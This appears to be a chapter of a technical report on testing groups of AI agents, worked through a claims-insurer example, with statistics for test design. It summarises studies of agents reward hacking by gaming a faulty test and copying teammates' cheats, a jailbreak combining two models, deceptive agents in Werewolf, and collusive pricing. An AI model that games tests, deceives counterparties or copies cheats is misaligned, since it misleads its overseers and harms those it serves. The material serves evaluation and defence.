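Even with a clear boundary, "the system is safe" would be a poor claim to test because it doesn't specify a version, a kind of harm or an acceptable rate. If the insurer paid out once without valid cover, its managers could argue that one mistake in a month is tolerable. If testers found no mistakes, a critic could still object that they had looked in the wrong place. Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record of testing methods can't support such broad claims about agents, though it can support narrower ones if the methods mature.

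They propose four claims for groups of agents. *Composition* means testers have re-established confidence in the whole group, and have measured, limited and explained any difference from what the separate tests suggested. *Interfaces* means testers can observe and characterise what passes between agents. *Attribution and propagation* means they can trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread. *Emergence* means they can detect and characterise capabilities or goals that arise from the group.

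The table turns these into statements for the insurer. All four concern one recorded version of the system operating within its declared conditions. The thresholds are invented, and in practice the board would set them.

| Claim | Statement | Measure and threshold | Test conditions | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | The group rarely pays without valid cover, and not much more often than separate tests predict | Fewer than 10 wrongful payments per 10,000 claims, and at most 3 above the prediction | Past claims, with estimates by shop employees | Head of claims |
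| Interfaces | The insurer can observe every message between agents, and altered messages rarely cause a wrongful payment | No message missing from the log; wrongful payment after fewer than 1% of alterations | Testers change dates, amounts and lists of items | Head of engineering |
| Attribution and propagation | Investigators can find where an error began, and few errors reach payment | Correct origin in at least 95% of cases; fewer than 5% reach payment | Known errors at each of the five agents | Head of audit |
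| Emergence | Monitoring detects specified changes in how the agents behave together | An alert within 24 hours in at least 90% of trials | Staged cases, such as two agents passing an item back and forth | Head of risk |

The composition claim has two parts because a low rate of wrongful payments may still be a surprise. Suppose that, in separate tests, the coverage agent wrongly confirms cover in 3 of 10,000 claims and the payment agent pays against its instructions in 1. If the errors fall on different claims, the insurer would expect 4 wrongful payments. The whole group makes 9. That is within the limit of 10 but 5 above the prediction, so the claim fails. The testers then move the coverage check to just before payment, and the figure falls to 5. The position of the check explains most of the excess, and the claim now passes. (The example ignores chance variation, which would matter a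 great deal with numbers this small.)

Richard and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment, in which testers repeat the same scenarios while varying how the agents connect and coordinate. They cite two studies in which the choice of software framework affected a group's performance about as much as the choice of model. They also cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, who attacked two apparently safe models. Each model alone complied with fewer than 3% of the attacks, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe output 43% of the time. This shows how much less safe models can be together than alone, but the attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the result doesn't indicate what an ordinary team of agents would do.

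The interface claim also covers people's instructions. Richard and colleagues treat a commander's first order as one more message that agents have to interpret, and the same is true of the insurer's written rules. If a manager writes "clear the backlog by Friday", testers can reword the instruction and see whether the settlement agent becomes more generous. They can also make many small changes to the messages between agents to learn which handoffs magnify a distortion, though they will find only the kinds of distortion they thought to try.

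Testers check the third claim by planting errors and following them. They can work through a published taxonomy of 14 ways in which groups of agents fail. A separate checker at each handoff could catch missing or impossible dates, but it would probably miss the intake agent's plausible misreading of 8 March as 3 March.

Emergence is the weakest of the four. Some emergent behaviour is welcome, since companies use groups of agents partly for their flexibility. Richard and colleagues point to a proposal by Rath to monitor 12 aspects of behaviour, including consistency, tool use and coordination, but the alarm thresholds remain unvalidated. A monitor also detects only behaviour that changes something it measures. The insurer can stage harmful patterns and test how reliably the monitor detects them, but it can't infer that no other harmful pattern exists.

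Narrow assurance claims also leave gaps between them. A group of agents that refused every claim for payment would make no wrongful payments, so it would pass the first part of the composition claim. The list of forbidden outcomes therefore includes refusing a valid claim for payment, which needs its own threshold and owner. The assessor should check that the finished assurance claims cover every outcome on the list.

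### Authority that narrows at each handoff

Those four claims rely on samples and judgement, but a claim about delegated authority can be stricter because software can check every action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies least privilege to every handoff, but in practice handoffs tend to lose details. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a typical sequence: the first agent summarises the user's request, a sub-agent receives part of the summary, and the sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user.

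*DelegateGuard* (2026) states the principle as a rule with five conditions. A grant records what an agent may do, and an agent may issue a new grant only if the new grant stays within the agent's own. The table applies the rule to the settlement agent and a sub-agent that prices spare parts.

| Part of the grant | Condition | Settlement agent | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The new purpose falls within the old one | Settle claim 4,217 | Price the parts for claim 4,217 |
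| Data | The new set is a subset of the old one | Estimate, price lists, past settlements | Estimate, price lists |
| Operations | Subset | Read, write, send, delegate | Read, write |
| Destinations | Subset | Claim file, repair shop | Claim file |
| Further handoffs | The new number is smaller | 1 | 0 |

If the settlement agent tried to let the sub-agent send data to a parts supplier's website, the software would refuse before the sub-agent started work, because the settlement agent has no permission to send anything there itself. This might be inconvenient if the supplier had the best prices, but a person would have to widen the original grant to allow the transfer.

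The grants then form a chain. *SentinelAgent* (2026) requires the chain to begin with a human user. At the insurer, this could be the employee who authorised the settlement agent to handle claims of that kind. Each later grant includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can replace a link unnoticed. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), software works backwards from the latest grant. It examines the signature at every link and checks whether the authority has narrowed and whether anybody has revoked it. It repeats the whole check each time instead of reusing earlier results.

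An example from Reid and colleagues shows why repeated checks matter. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, and during several days of negotiation a manager corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the seller is another company, the buyer has to seek a remedy through the marketplace's dispute process.

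Numerical limits need extra care because they can add up. Suppose the settlement agent may commit $5,000 and creates three sub-agents with limits of $4,000 each. Each limit is lower than the parent's, but together the sub-agents could commit $12,000. *Bounded Agents* (2026) addresses this with software outside the agents that records their actions and checks the record before each new one. The same software calculates each new agent's authority as the overlap between its parent's authority and the permissions of its role. It also enforces six ceilings that the agents can't negotiate, including limits on the number of handoffs, the cost of computing and the amount of irreversible change.

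The insurer can now state a claim that a machine can check: every payment traces back through valid grants to a named employee, and no grant exceeds the one it came from. The measure is the number of payments that break this rule, and the threshold is zero. The head of security owns the claim, which depends on the bank accepting payment requests only through the checking software. Testers should also submit expired, revoked and overly broad grants to check that the software rejects them.

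This is a strong claim about authority, but it has limits. Software can easily check that one list of destinations is contained in another, but it can't work out on its own that pricing parts falls within settling a claim. Somebody has to define which purposes include which, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that this ordering has to come from the field of use. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model may also choose the initial scope. Cryptography only prevents later agents from widening that scope, so if the first grant is too broad, every check can succeed and the sub-agent will still have too much authority. These designs are also new, and *Authorization Architectures* describes narrowing at each handoff as an intuition that a few early sources share, not a settled consensus.

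The gearbox payment would pass the check because the settlement agent was entitled to accept items, the payment agent was entitled to pay, and neither exceeded its authority. A claim about authority therefore can't replace the composition claim. Authority is also easiest to check within one organisation, which controls the keys at the start of the chain. For a repair shop's agent, the chain begins with somebody at the shop, and the insurer has to trust whoever vouches for that person.

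### When nobody can list the other agents

The insurer can declare a boundary by writing "any repair shop's agent may submit an estimate" in its record, but testers still won't know which agents to expect. New ones can arrive every day, and the insurer has no right to test the agent of a shop it has no contract with. Random sampling wouldn't solve the problem, because testers can't reach the whole population. Shops' agents would also respond to the insurer's behavior. If the settlement agent never disputed charges below $50, they might soon add many charges of $49.

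Restricting the system's scope is the most dependable response available now. The insurer could require unknown shops to use a fixed form, refuse to bargain with them, and pay only for items that the coverage agent has checked. The claim to test would then be that the insurer's own software never pays for an unchecked item, whatever anyone submits. Testers can look for counterexamples without knowing who the shops are or predicting what they will do. However, a shop could still describe damage that never happened, and the insurer would lose some flexibility.

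The insurer could arrange a shared test environment for the 80 shops in its network, where all the parties' agents could interact. Reid and colleagues consider such environments necessary because deceptive bargaining and collusion arise between parties with different interests, and no company can accurately imitate another's hidden agent. Researchers are developing these environments, but methods for letting independent organisations enter their own agents still need work. The tests would not cover shops outside the network or changes that members later made to their agents. If the shops refused to take part, the insurer could simulate them, perhaps with copies of its own agent, but the results would largely reflect its own assumptions about how shops behave.

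An admission test requires less of the other side. Each new agent might have to complete 200 standard negotiations before it could connect. This would exclude plainly faulty agents but be much less effective against a shop trying to hide that its agent can deceive, because no number of honest negotiations shows that it can't. The test also examines agents one at a time, so it provides little evidence of how they behave together. Without reliable identities, a rejected agent could return under another name.

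The insurer also cannot rely on its own agents to recognise a bad counterparty. Reid and colleagues cite experiments with a version of the party game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the others. Agents playing the deceivers won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players.

Population monitoring examines the behaviour of many agents together. If the average estimate for a new bumper rose by a fifth across all shops, the insurer could notice it even though each estimate looked ordinary. Reid and colleagues give an example from German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, though the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. But monitoring detects harm only after it has begun, and a price rise could also have an innocent cause, such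 as more expensive parts. The insurer also sees only its own claims. A platform within a federation could pool data from several insurers and suspend the agents involved, but no operator could do this in an open environment, and it is unclear who would have the legal authority to halt trading across several platforms.

The insurer could reasonably use shared tests and pooled monitoring for its network, and the fixed form for everybody else. It should make separate claims for the two groups. For the network, it can estimate how often wrongful payments occur with the agents it has tested. For unknown shops, it can claim only that its own limits hold, because no current method can estimate how often an open population of agents would get paid without valid cover.

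## Designing tests of the whole group of agents

The insurer's composition claim compares how often the group pays wrongly with the rate predicted from separate tests of the agents. Testers therefore need results for each agent alone and for the group, collected under the same conditions.

### From one agent to the full assembly

A test programme for the insurer could have four stages:

1. *Each agent alone.* Testers supply every message that the agent would normally receive from the others.
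2. *Pairs.* Two agents exchange their own messages while testers supply the rest. Five agents form ten pairs.
3. *The full assembly.* All five agents process complete claims, with the tools, memory and channels listed in the insurer's record of the system.
4. *The assembly under faults.* The agents process the same claims again, but testers damage messages, withhold records or plant false notes.

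Testing each agent alone before testing the group makes failures easier to locate. If the coverage agent misreads exclusions when it works alone, testers can find that out without running all five agents. The solo results also provide a baseline for the group's error rate. Suppose each agent makes a serious error in 1% of claims, the errors are independent, and any one of them leads to a wrongful payment. The group should then pay wrongly in 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of claims. If it pays wrongly in 8%, interaction has added about three percentage points. If the figure is 2%, the agents are catching some of one another's errors. Without the baseline, testers could not tell whether to work on the agents or on the connections between them.

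Pair tests check the handoffs, but they can miss failures that involve more parties. The gearbox payment, for example, depends on the settlement agent, the payment agent and a repair shop's late addition. If testers run only those two agents on a file with an up-to-date coverage check, the failure doesn't occur.

A different solo baseline gives the whole job to one agent. Without it, an insurer testing its five-agent system can't tell whether one agent would do the job better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group across six benchmarks and 260 configurations, giving both the same tools and instructions and matching their computing budgets. On financial analysis, a group with a coordinator raised the average success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, the single agent averaged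 56.8%, while the four kinds of group averaged between 17.0% and 34.6%. Financial research splits into parts that agents can work on in parallel, but in the Minecraft task, groups used their computing budgets to discuss steps that one agent could just take.

The baseline must also match the group test in every respect except the one under study. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how easily a mismatch can mislead. It studies reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An agent could pass only by writing code to game that test, which its instructions forbade.

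In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's work. The difference seems to have come from an extra sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

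### Choosing which arrangements to test

The insurer will run one arrangement of its agents at a time, but it has to choose that arrangement and may later change it. Testers call the things they vary *factors* and the options for each one *levels*. Four factors with three levels each would cover many of the insurer's choices:

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology | Chain: each agent messages the next | Hub: one agent relays all messages | Mesh: every agent can message every other |
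| Model mix | One model for all five agents | A second model for the coverage agent | Five different models |
| Coordination rule | The last agent to act decides | The majority decides | Any agent can veto |
| Memory | Wiped after each claim | Private notes | Shared notes |

A full factorial design tests every combination, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 arrangements. It shows whether the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, shared notes might be harmless when the agents use five different models but spread mistakes when they all use the same one. At 500 claims per arrangement, however, the insurer would need 40,500 runs.

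A pairwise design is much cheaper. It includes every combination of two levels from different factors at least once, and here nine arrangements are enough:

| | Topology | Models | Rule | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chain | One | Last | Wiped |
| 2 | Chain | Two | Majority | Shared |
| 3 | Chain | Five | Veto | Private |
| 4 | Hub | One | Majority | Private |
| 5 | Hub | Two | Veto | Wiped |
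| 6 | Hub | Five | Last | Shared |
| 7 | Mesh | One | Veto | Shared |
| 8 | Mesh | Two | Last | Private |
| 9 | Mesh | Five | Majority | Wiped |

Any three factors with three settings each have 27 possible combinations, and nine arrangements can include only nine of them. They could therefore miss a failure that occurs only when a mesh, a single model and majority rule are combined. Suppose an ambiguous repair description misleads most copies of the model. In a mesh, the copies read one another's verdicts, and most of those that objected change theirs to approval. The item then passes by majority vote despite the remaining objection.

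The pairwise design tests every pair of those conditions, but none of its tests fails. In arrangement 4, the agents can't read one another's verdicts, so enough doubters keep their objections. In arrangement 7, the last objector vetoes the item, and in arrangement 9, the description misleads fewer of the models. The insurer could pass all nine tests and then launch the one combination that fails. If testers don't know which three-way combination is dangerous, the design has a one-in-three chance of including it. A well-chosen set of 27 arrangements would include every three-way combination, with a third as many arrangements as the full design.

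The nine-arrangement design also makes it hard to explain a failure it finds. Its nine average results are just enough to estimate an overall average and two differences for each of the four factors, so testers cannot separate the effect of one factor from the effect of two acting together. If arrangement 7 fails, testers have to run further arrangements that change one factor at a time.

Real agents show effects of this kind. In Vaid's experiments, the effect of an honest agent's warning about the faulty test depended on how the shared record labelled an earlier cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record gave the cheat no label, but 82% did if it marked the cheat as accepted. A tester who tried warnings only on unlabelled records would have thought them fairly effective. Results also depended on the model. With an accepted cheat in view and no warning, Anthropic's Claude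 Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

But that doesn't make one company's models safe in every arrangement. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

The insurer could use the nine arrangements early on to discard plainly bad designs, and the 27 arrangements before it commits to a design. The arrangement it intends to launch needs many more runs than the others, and the insurer has to calculate that number separately.

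### Putting faults into the handoffs

Fault injection at a handoff changes only what passes between agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built software that intercepts messages between agents and can lose, delay, duplicate or corrupt them, or deliver only part of them. The researchers injected faults into requests for action, results returned by tools, and evidence sent to an agent that verifies or decides. They ran more than 29,000 tests on 100 tasks.

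Two of their precautions are worth copying. They recorded whether each planned fault actually reached the receiving agent, because some runs end before the fault can occur. Counting those runs as survived faults would make the system look more robust than it was. They also sent the messages in fault-free runs through the same interception software, so the software itself could not explain a difference between runs with and without faults.

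Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Among the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. For partly delivered messages, the share was 76.2%. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, also found that faulty runs often finish without an error signal.

Testers should insert plausible faults as well as garbled messages that any software would reject. At the insurer, for example, the coverage agent might write, "Bumper and headlamp covered; gearbox excluded." If the second half is lost, the message still looks complete, and the payment agent has no sign that an exclusion is missing.

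They can start from a list of known failures to decide which faults to plant. Cemri, Pan and colleagues identified 14 failure modes by studying 150 traces closely, then assembled more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven popular software frameworks (*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, 2025). The table groups the modes into the paper's three categories and adds a test of the insurer for each.

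| Category | Failure modes | Example test |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop | Remove the early messages from a long claim and see whether the agents repeat finished work |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against stated reasoning | Remove the accident date and see whether the coverage agent asks for it |
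| Checking the result | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete checks; incorrect checks | Add an item after the coverage check and see whether any agent notices |

The taxonomy's failure modes are mostly symptoms, so testers can't always inject them directly. For instance, they can't make an agent ignore a colleague's message, but they can deliver the message late or among 20 others and see how the agent responds. Testers can then use the taxonomy as a coverage list, ticking off a mode once they have run a test that could have produced it and have a way to recognise it. The ticks only show which failures were tested for, so testers need the test results to judge how well the system resisted them.

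The list is incomplete, even for agents that share a goal. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared three failures of forecasting agents with the taxonomy. One, in which agents seeking consensus settled on a midpoint, did not fit any single entry well.

Larger gaps appear when agents work for different parties. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private documents and instructions, and derived a separate list of 20 failure modes. Lead agents filed their work before others had replied, or reported documents as "not provided" when an agent they had never contacted held them. No agent in any trace went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

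Once the repair shops' agents arrive, the insurer needs tests for this kind of failure too. A simulated shop could falsely tell the settlement agent that an assessor had already approved a higher labour rate. The insurer's own records would show that no assessor had, so testers can see whether the settlement agent checks them. Shekkizhar and colleagues also recommend judging each agent against the interests of the party it represents, because a single score for the completed task can hide that one side did badly. For example, a quick settlement might score well even though the insurer paid for work the shop never did.

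### Rules that software can check

A fault test produces a trace, and somebody has to decide whether the system passed. Reading thousands of traces takes too long, and automated graders have reliability problems. For some failures, it is enough to check the trace against an exact rule, which Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) call a contract in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*. A contract is a condition that software can evaluate as true or false, either for one recorded step or for a whole sequence.

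The record of each step lists the agent, its action, the result and the supporting evidence. When a contract fails, the software can identify the first step that broke it. Testers also save the random seed, the tools' responses and the planted faults so that they can replay the run after a repair.

The contracts that Paduraru and colleagues suggest include one requiring a measure of unfinished work to fall at least once in every *w* consecutive steps, unless the run ends. The measure might add up open subtasks, pending approvals and retries. At the insurer, this could catch the coverage and settlement agents sending a doubtful item back and forth.

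Another contract requires a verification step within the *h* steps before any action with outside effects. Suppose the insurer sets *h* at 10. The coverage agent checks the claim at step 4, a repair shop adds the gearbox at step 7, and the payment agent pays at step 9. The verification took place only five steps before the payment, so the contract is satisfied and the wrongful payment goes through. The insurer needs a stricter rule for each item *x*:

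latest change to *x* < approval of *x* < payment for *x*

The terms are step numbers, and the approval must come from the coverage agent. The gearbox fails this contract because the coverage agent never approved it. The example shows that a precise contract can still miss the failure that matters.

Paduraru and colleagues also define a containment contract for planted faults. If testers plant a fault at step *t*, the system must detect it by step *t* + *w* and correct it within *w′* steps of detecting it. The final output must also satisfy all the relevant contracts. Suppose the insurer sets *w* at 5 and *w′* at 3, and testers change an accident date at step 2. An agent must notice the change by step 7. If one notices it at step 6, the system must correct it by step 9. If the system meets the contract for 150 of 200 planted faults, its containment rate is 75%.

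A system could also score well by blocking almost everything, so the researchers recommend reporting how often it allowed, rewrote or blocked an action.

Contracts work best for catching steps out of order, permission violations and missing checks, and less well for catching false statements. Software can confirm that the coverage agent checked the accident date, but it needs a trustworthy source to tell whether the date is right. In a fault test, the testers know the right date because they planted the wrong one, but they don't have that advantage when the system handles real claims.

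The paper sets out the record format, the contracts, a search procedure and the metrics, and shows that several common failures can be written as rules for software to check. It reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how many serious failures such rules would catch in practice, how many false alarms they would raise, or how well containment rates in tests would predict containment in use. The researchers were still working on an empirical study.

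The search procedure is a form of adversarial testing. Testers look for the smallest change that makes the system break a contract, rather than taking faults from a list. They give each kind of change a score, based for example on the number of words altered or tool failures triggered, and limit the total score. The search can try changes at random or build on those that came closest to causing a failure. The testing is adversarial because it looks for the worst case within that limit, but the changes need not resemble an attack. Rewording one line of an estimate and delaying one policy record might be enough.

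Testers should report these results separately from ordinary failure rates. If 30 of 100 searches find a wrongful payment, the insurer should not expect to pay 30% of its claims wrongly, because the searches were designed to find failures. An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret, but it is more convincing if the same procedure can find weaknesses planted beforehand.

### Why whole networks must be randomised

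To find out whether a new rule makes agents safer, testers normally give it to some agents at random and compare them with the rest. This works badly when agents influence one another, and Vaid's study suggests that this influence can be strong.

Vaid preregistered the study's 17 experiments, writing down the design and planned analysis of each before running it. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About four-fifths of that total ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared file that showed their teammates' earlier code and, usually, whether the system had accepted it.

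Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The best evidence that the cheat caused the difference comes from experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw by writing the shared record himself. When the record held one accepted cheat instead of none, the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96%. Among gpt-4.1 agents the share went from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra agents, which cheated 17% of the time without the example, did so 58% of the time with it. Rejecting cheats did not fully solve the problem. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated.

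These rates are high partly because honest code could never pass the faulty test. All the tasks were programming problems of this one kind, so the 94% rate doesn't predict how often an insurer's agents would copy a bad payment. But settlement agents that consult a shared file of past claims could similarly treat an inflated payment marked "paid" as a precedent. The insurer can test this by planting one such payment in some copies of the file and leaving it out of others.

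Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because, apart from placing the planted cheater, Vaid did not choose which agents had cheating neighbours. Agents in the same network shared a problem, and some problems may be more tempting to cheat on than others. All the cheating took place on one of the two problems used, while all 3,055 agents working on the other followed the rule. The 44% and 2% therefore show that cheating was concentrated among neighbours, but not how much of it the neighbours caused.

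Vaid's test of warnings avoids this difficulty because it compares whole networks. After three rounds, 30% of agents cheated in networks where honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where honest agents posted warnings. Suppose a tester had instead warned half the agents in every network. The warned agents would have cheated less, so their unwarned neighbours would have seen fewer cheats and probably cheated less. If the rates were 15% for warned agents and 20% for unwarned ones, the tester would report a benefit of five percentage points, although warning the whole network cuts cheating by 18 points.

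Statisticians call this problem interference, which means that the treatment given to one subject changes the outcome for another. The remedy is to randomise whole networks. The insurer could run 20 separate copies of its five-agent system in simulation and randomly choose ten to receive a new rule. The copies must not share notes or files. Each also needs its own simulated repair shops, because a shop's agent that dealt with two copies could carry what it learned from one to the other.

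The drawback is that the network becomes the unit of comparison, so 12 networks of 256 agents provide much less information than 3,072 agents working separately. Vaid also found that cheating reached 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were linked to one another and 34% in networks with random links, but the published counts suggest that each figure comes from only two networks. Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power to detect a difference.

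What agents see in one test can also affect how they behave in the next. In another experiment, agents finished one problem and then faced a new one, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started the first problem with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Testers should therefore start each run with fresh agents and a known memory, unless they are studying the effects of memory.

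### How topology changes the spread of errors

Kim and colleagues compared agent topologies and reported an error amplification factor of 17.2 for independent agents, which never communicate and whose answers are simply joined together, and 4.4 for agents with a coordinator. These factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produce during a run. They do not mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent.

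The paper also defines a simpler measure, the group's error rate divided by the single agent's, and puts it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents succeeded in 46.6% of tasks and independent groups in 37.0%, so their error rates were 53.4% and 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. Groups with a coordinator succeeded in 46.3%, which gives a ratio of about 1.01. Error amplification, which the larger factors measure, had no statistically significant effect on performance once the researchers accounted for other features of coordination. The results favour a coordinator over agents that never communicate, but by much less than the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 suggest.

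A later study by Zhou and colleagues seems to point the other way. A flat workflow completed 53.0% of tasks despite damaged messages, while a sequential one completed 3.3% and a hierarchical one 3.2%. Nearly all of this advantage arose in messages carrying evidence to the agent that would verify it or decide. When those messages disappeared, the flat workflow's success rate was more than 66 percentage points higher. When requests or tool results were damaged, the workflows differed by less than one percentage point, so a tester who damaged only those would have concluded that topology made no difference.

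The two studies can both be right because they examined different errors. In Kim and colleagues' groups, the coordinator could catch mistakes that the agents had made. Zhou and colleagues damaged messages in transit, and an agent can't check evidence it doesn't receive. The flat workflow did better mainly because the evidence could arrive by another route. If everything goes through a hub, the insurer may catch more misread dates, but losing one message from the coverage agent could do more harm. The payment agent could read the coverage record directly as a backup, though this would not help if the same fault affected both routes. Zhou and colleagues found that recovery failed when that happened.

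Topology also seems to affect which kinds of failure occur. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 851 of the traces that Cemri and colleagues labelled. Layered pipelines tended to lose information as it passed between agents, while groups with a central agent had more trouble verifying results. Agents that shared a pool of messages more often drifted from the specification or contradicted themselves. The traces came from several software frameworks, so the software could have caused some of these differences. But Liu and colleagues report broadly the same patterns in 408 further traces, for which they built every topology in one framework.

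This helps testers choose faults for each arrangement. They could remove facts early in a chain, give the hub a flawed acceptance rule, or leave an ambiguous note in a shared file. To compare arrangements fairly, though, they have to plant the same faults in all of them.

They also have to control how much the agents communicate. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out that changing the topology changes the volume of communication unless the experimenter fixes a communication budget. A chain of five agents has four one-way links, while a mesh of five has 20. If the mesh catches more errors, the reason might be its shape or the additional messages. The insurer can separate the two effects by comparing the arrangements once with the same total number of messages and once with each running as it would in practice.

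## Calculating how many test runs are needed

Before the insurer launches its chosen arrangement, it has to decide how many claims to test it on. The number depends mostly on how rare wrongful payments have to be and on whether the test runs are independent.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose that a system pays wrongly in a share *p* of claims and that no run affects any other. The chance that *n* runs all come out clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, and call it the 95% upper bound:

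(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the underlying result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). Small samples need the exact equation. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

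One wrongful payment a month, out of 10,000 claims, is a rate of 1 in 10,000. To show that its rate is lower, the insurer needs about 30,000 clean runs, equal to three months of claims. For the looser limit in its composition claim, 10 per 10,000, it needs about 3,000.

Those figures allow for no failures at all. The number of runs rises with each wrongful payment that testers find:

| Wrongful payments found | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
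|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

*CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software trained by trial and error, reports a similar pattern for an easier target. Showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 45 runs if none fail and 132 if three fail.

Testers should choose a row before they start. If they plan 30,000 runs, find one wrongful payment and then extend the test to 47,400, they give a bad system two chances to pass. A system exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Some statistical bounds remain valid whenever testers stop, but they generally require more runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses one of these bounds.

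A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. If the true failure rate were 1 in 30,000, a third of the maximum allowed, the insurer would still have only a 37% chance of seeing 30,000 runs without a failure. It may be worth planning for 77,500 runs and allowing up to three failures, because such a system would then pass about three times out of four.

How large a test must be depends on the rate of harm it is meant to rule out. Kaur considers AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests for testing models. For a kind of harm that occurs in 1% of responses, 299 clean results are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model below 5%, so AdvBench is large enough. But it can hardly distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, because a model with the higher rate is still 0.77 times as likely to produce 520 clean results as a model with the lower one.

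### What counts as one observation

A larger system produces more data per run, but agents in the same run tend to go wrong together because they read the same claim and one another's messages. If a company runs an assembly of 50 agents 1,000 times, it can record 50,000 pieces of agent behaviour, but these provide less evidence than 50,000 independent observations would.

Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the agents' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Suppose that each of *m* agents has an error indicator with variance σ². If the errors were independent, the total for one run would have variance *m*σ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of agents:

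*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of observations by it gives the number of independent observations that would provide the same precision. For 1,000 runs of 50 agents, the results are:

| Correlation, ρ | Design effect | Effective observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 33,600 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 8,500 |
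| 0.5 | 25.5 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 50 | 1,000 |

Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment. *Glycaemic control for patients with severe acute brain injury*, a protocol for a review of such trials, warns that ignoring the correlation makes results look more precise than they are. It assumes a correlation of 0.1 when a trial doesn't report one. That value is a convention from medicine, so the insurer should measure the correlation for its own agents.

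The effective number of observations also depends on which failure is being measured. The 8,500 observations help to estimate how often an individual agent misreads a date. But a wrongful payment is a failure of the whole system, so each run counts as one observation however many agents took part, and there are only 1,000 runs. If no run contains a wrongful payment, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, which for the insurer would mean as many as 30 wrongful payments a month.

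Whole runs can be correlated too. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) measured teams of coding agents in separate sessions. One configuration averaged 31.4 messages per run in one session and 2.0 in another, although the model's identifier had not changed. Results varied most from session to session on tasks that left the agents free to organise themselves. A thousand runs in one afternoon may therefore provide less information than a thousand spread over several weeks.

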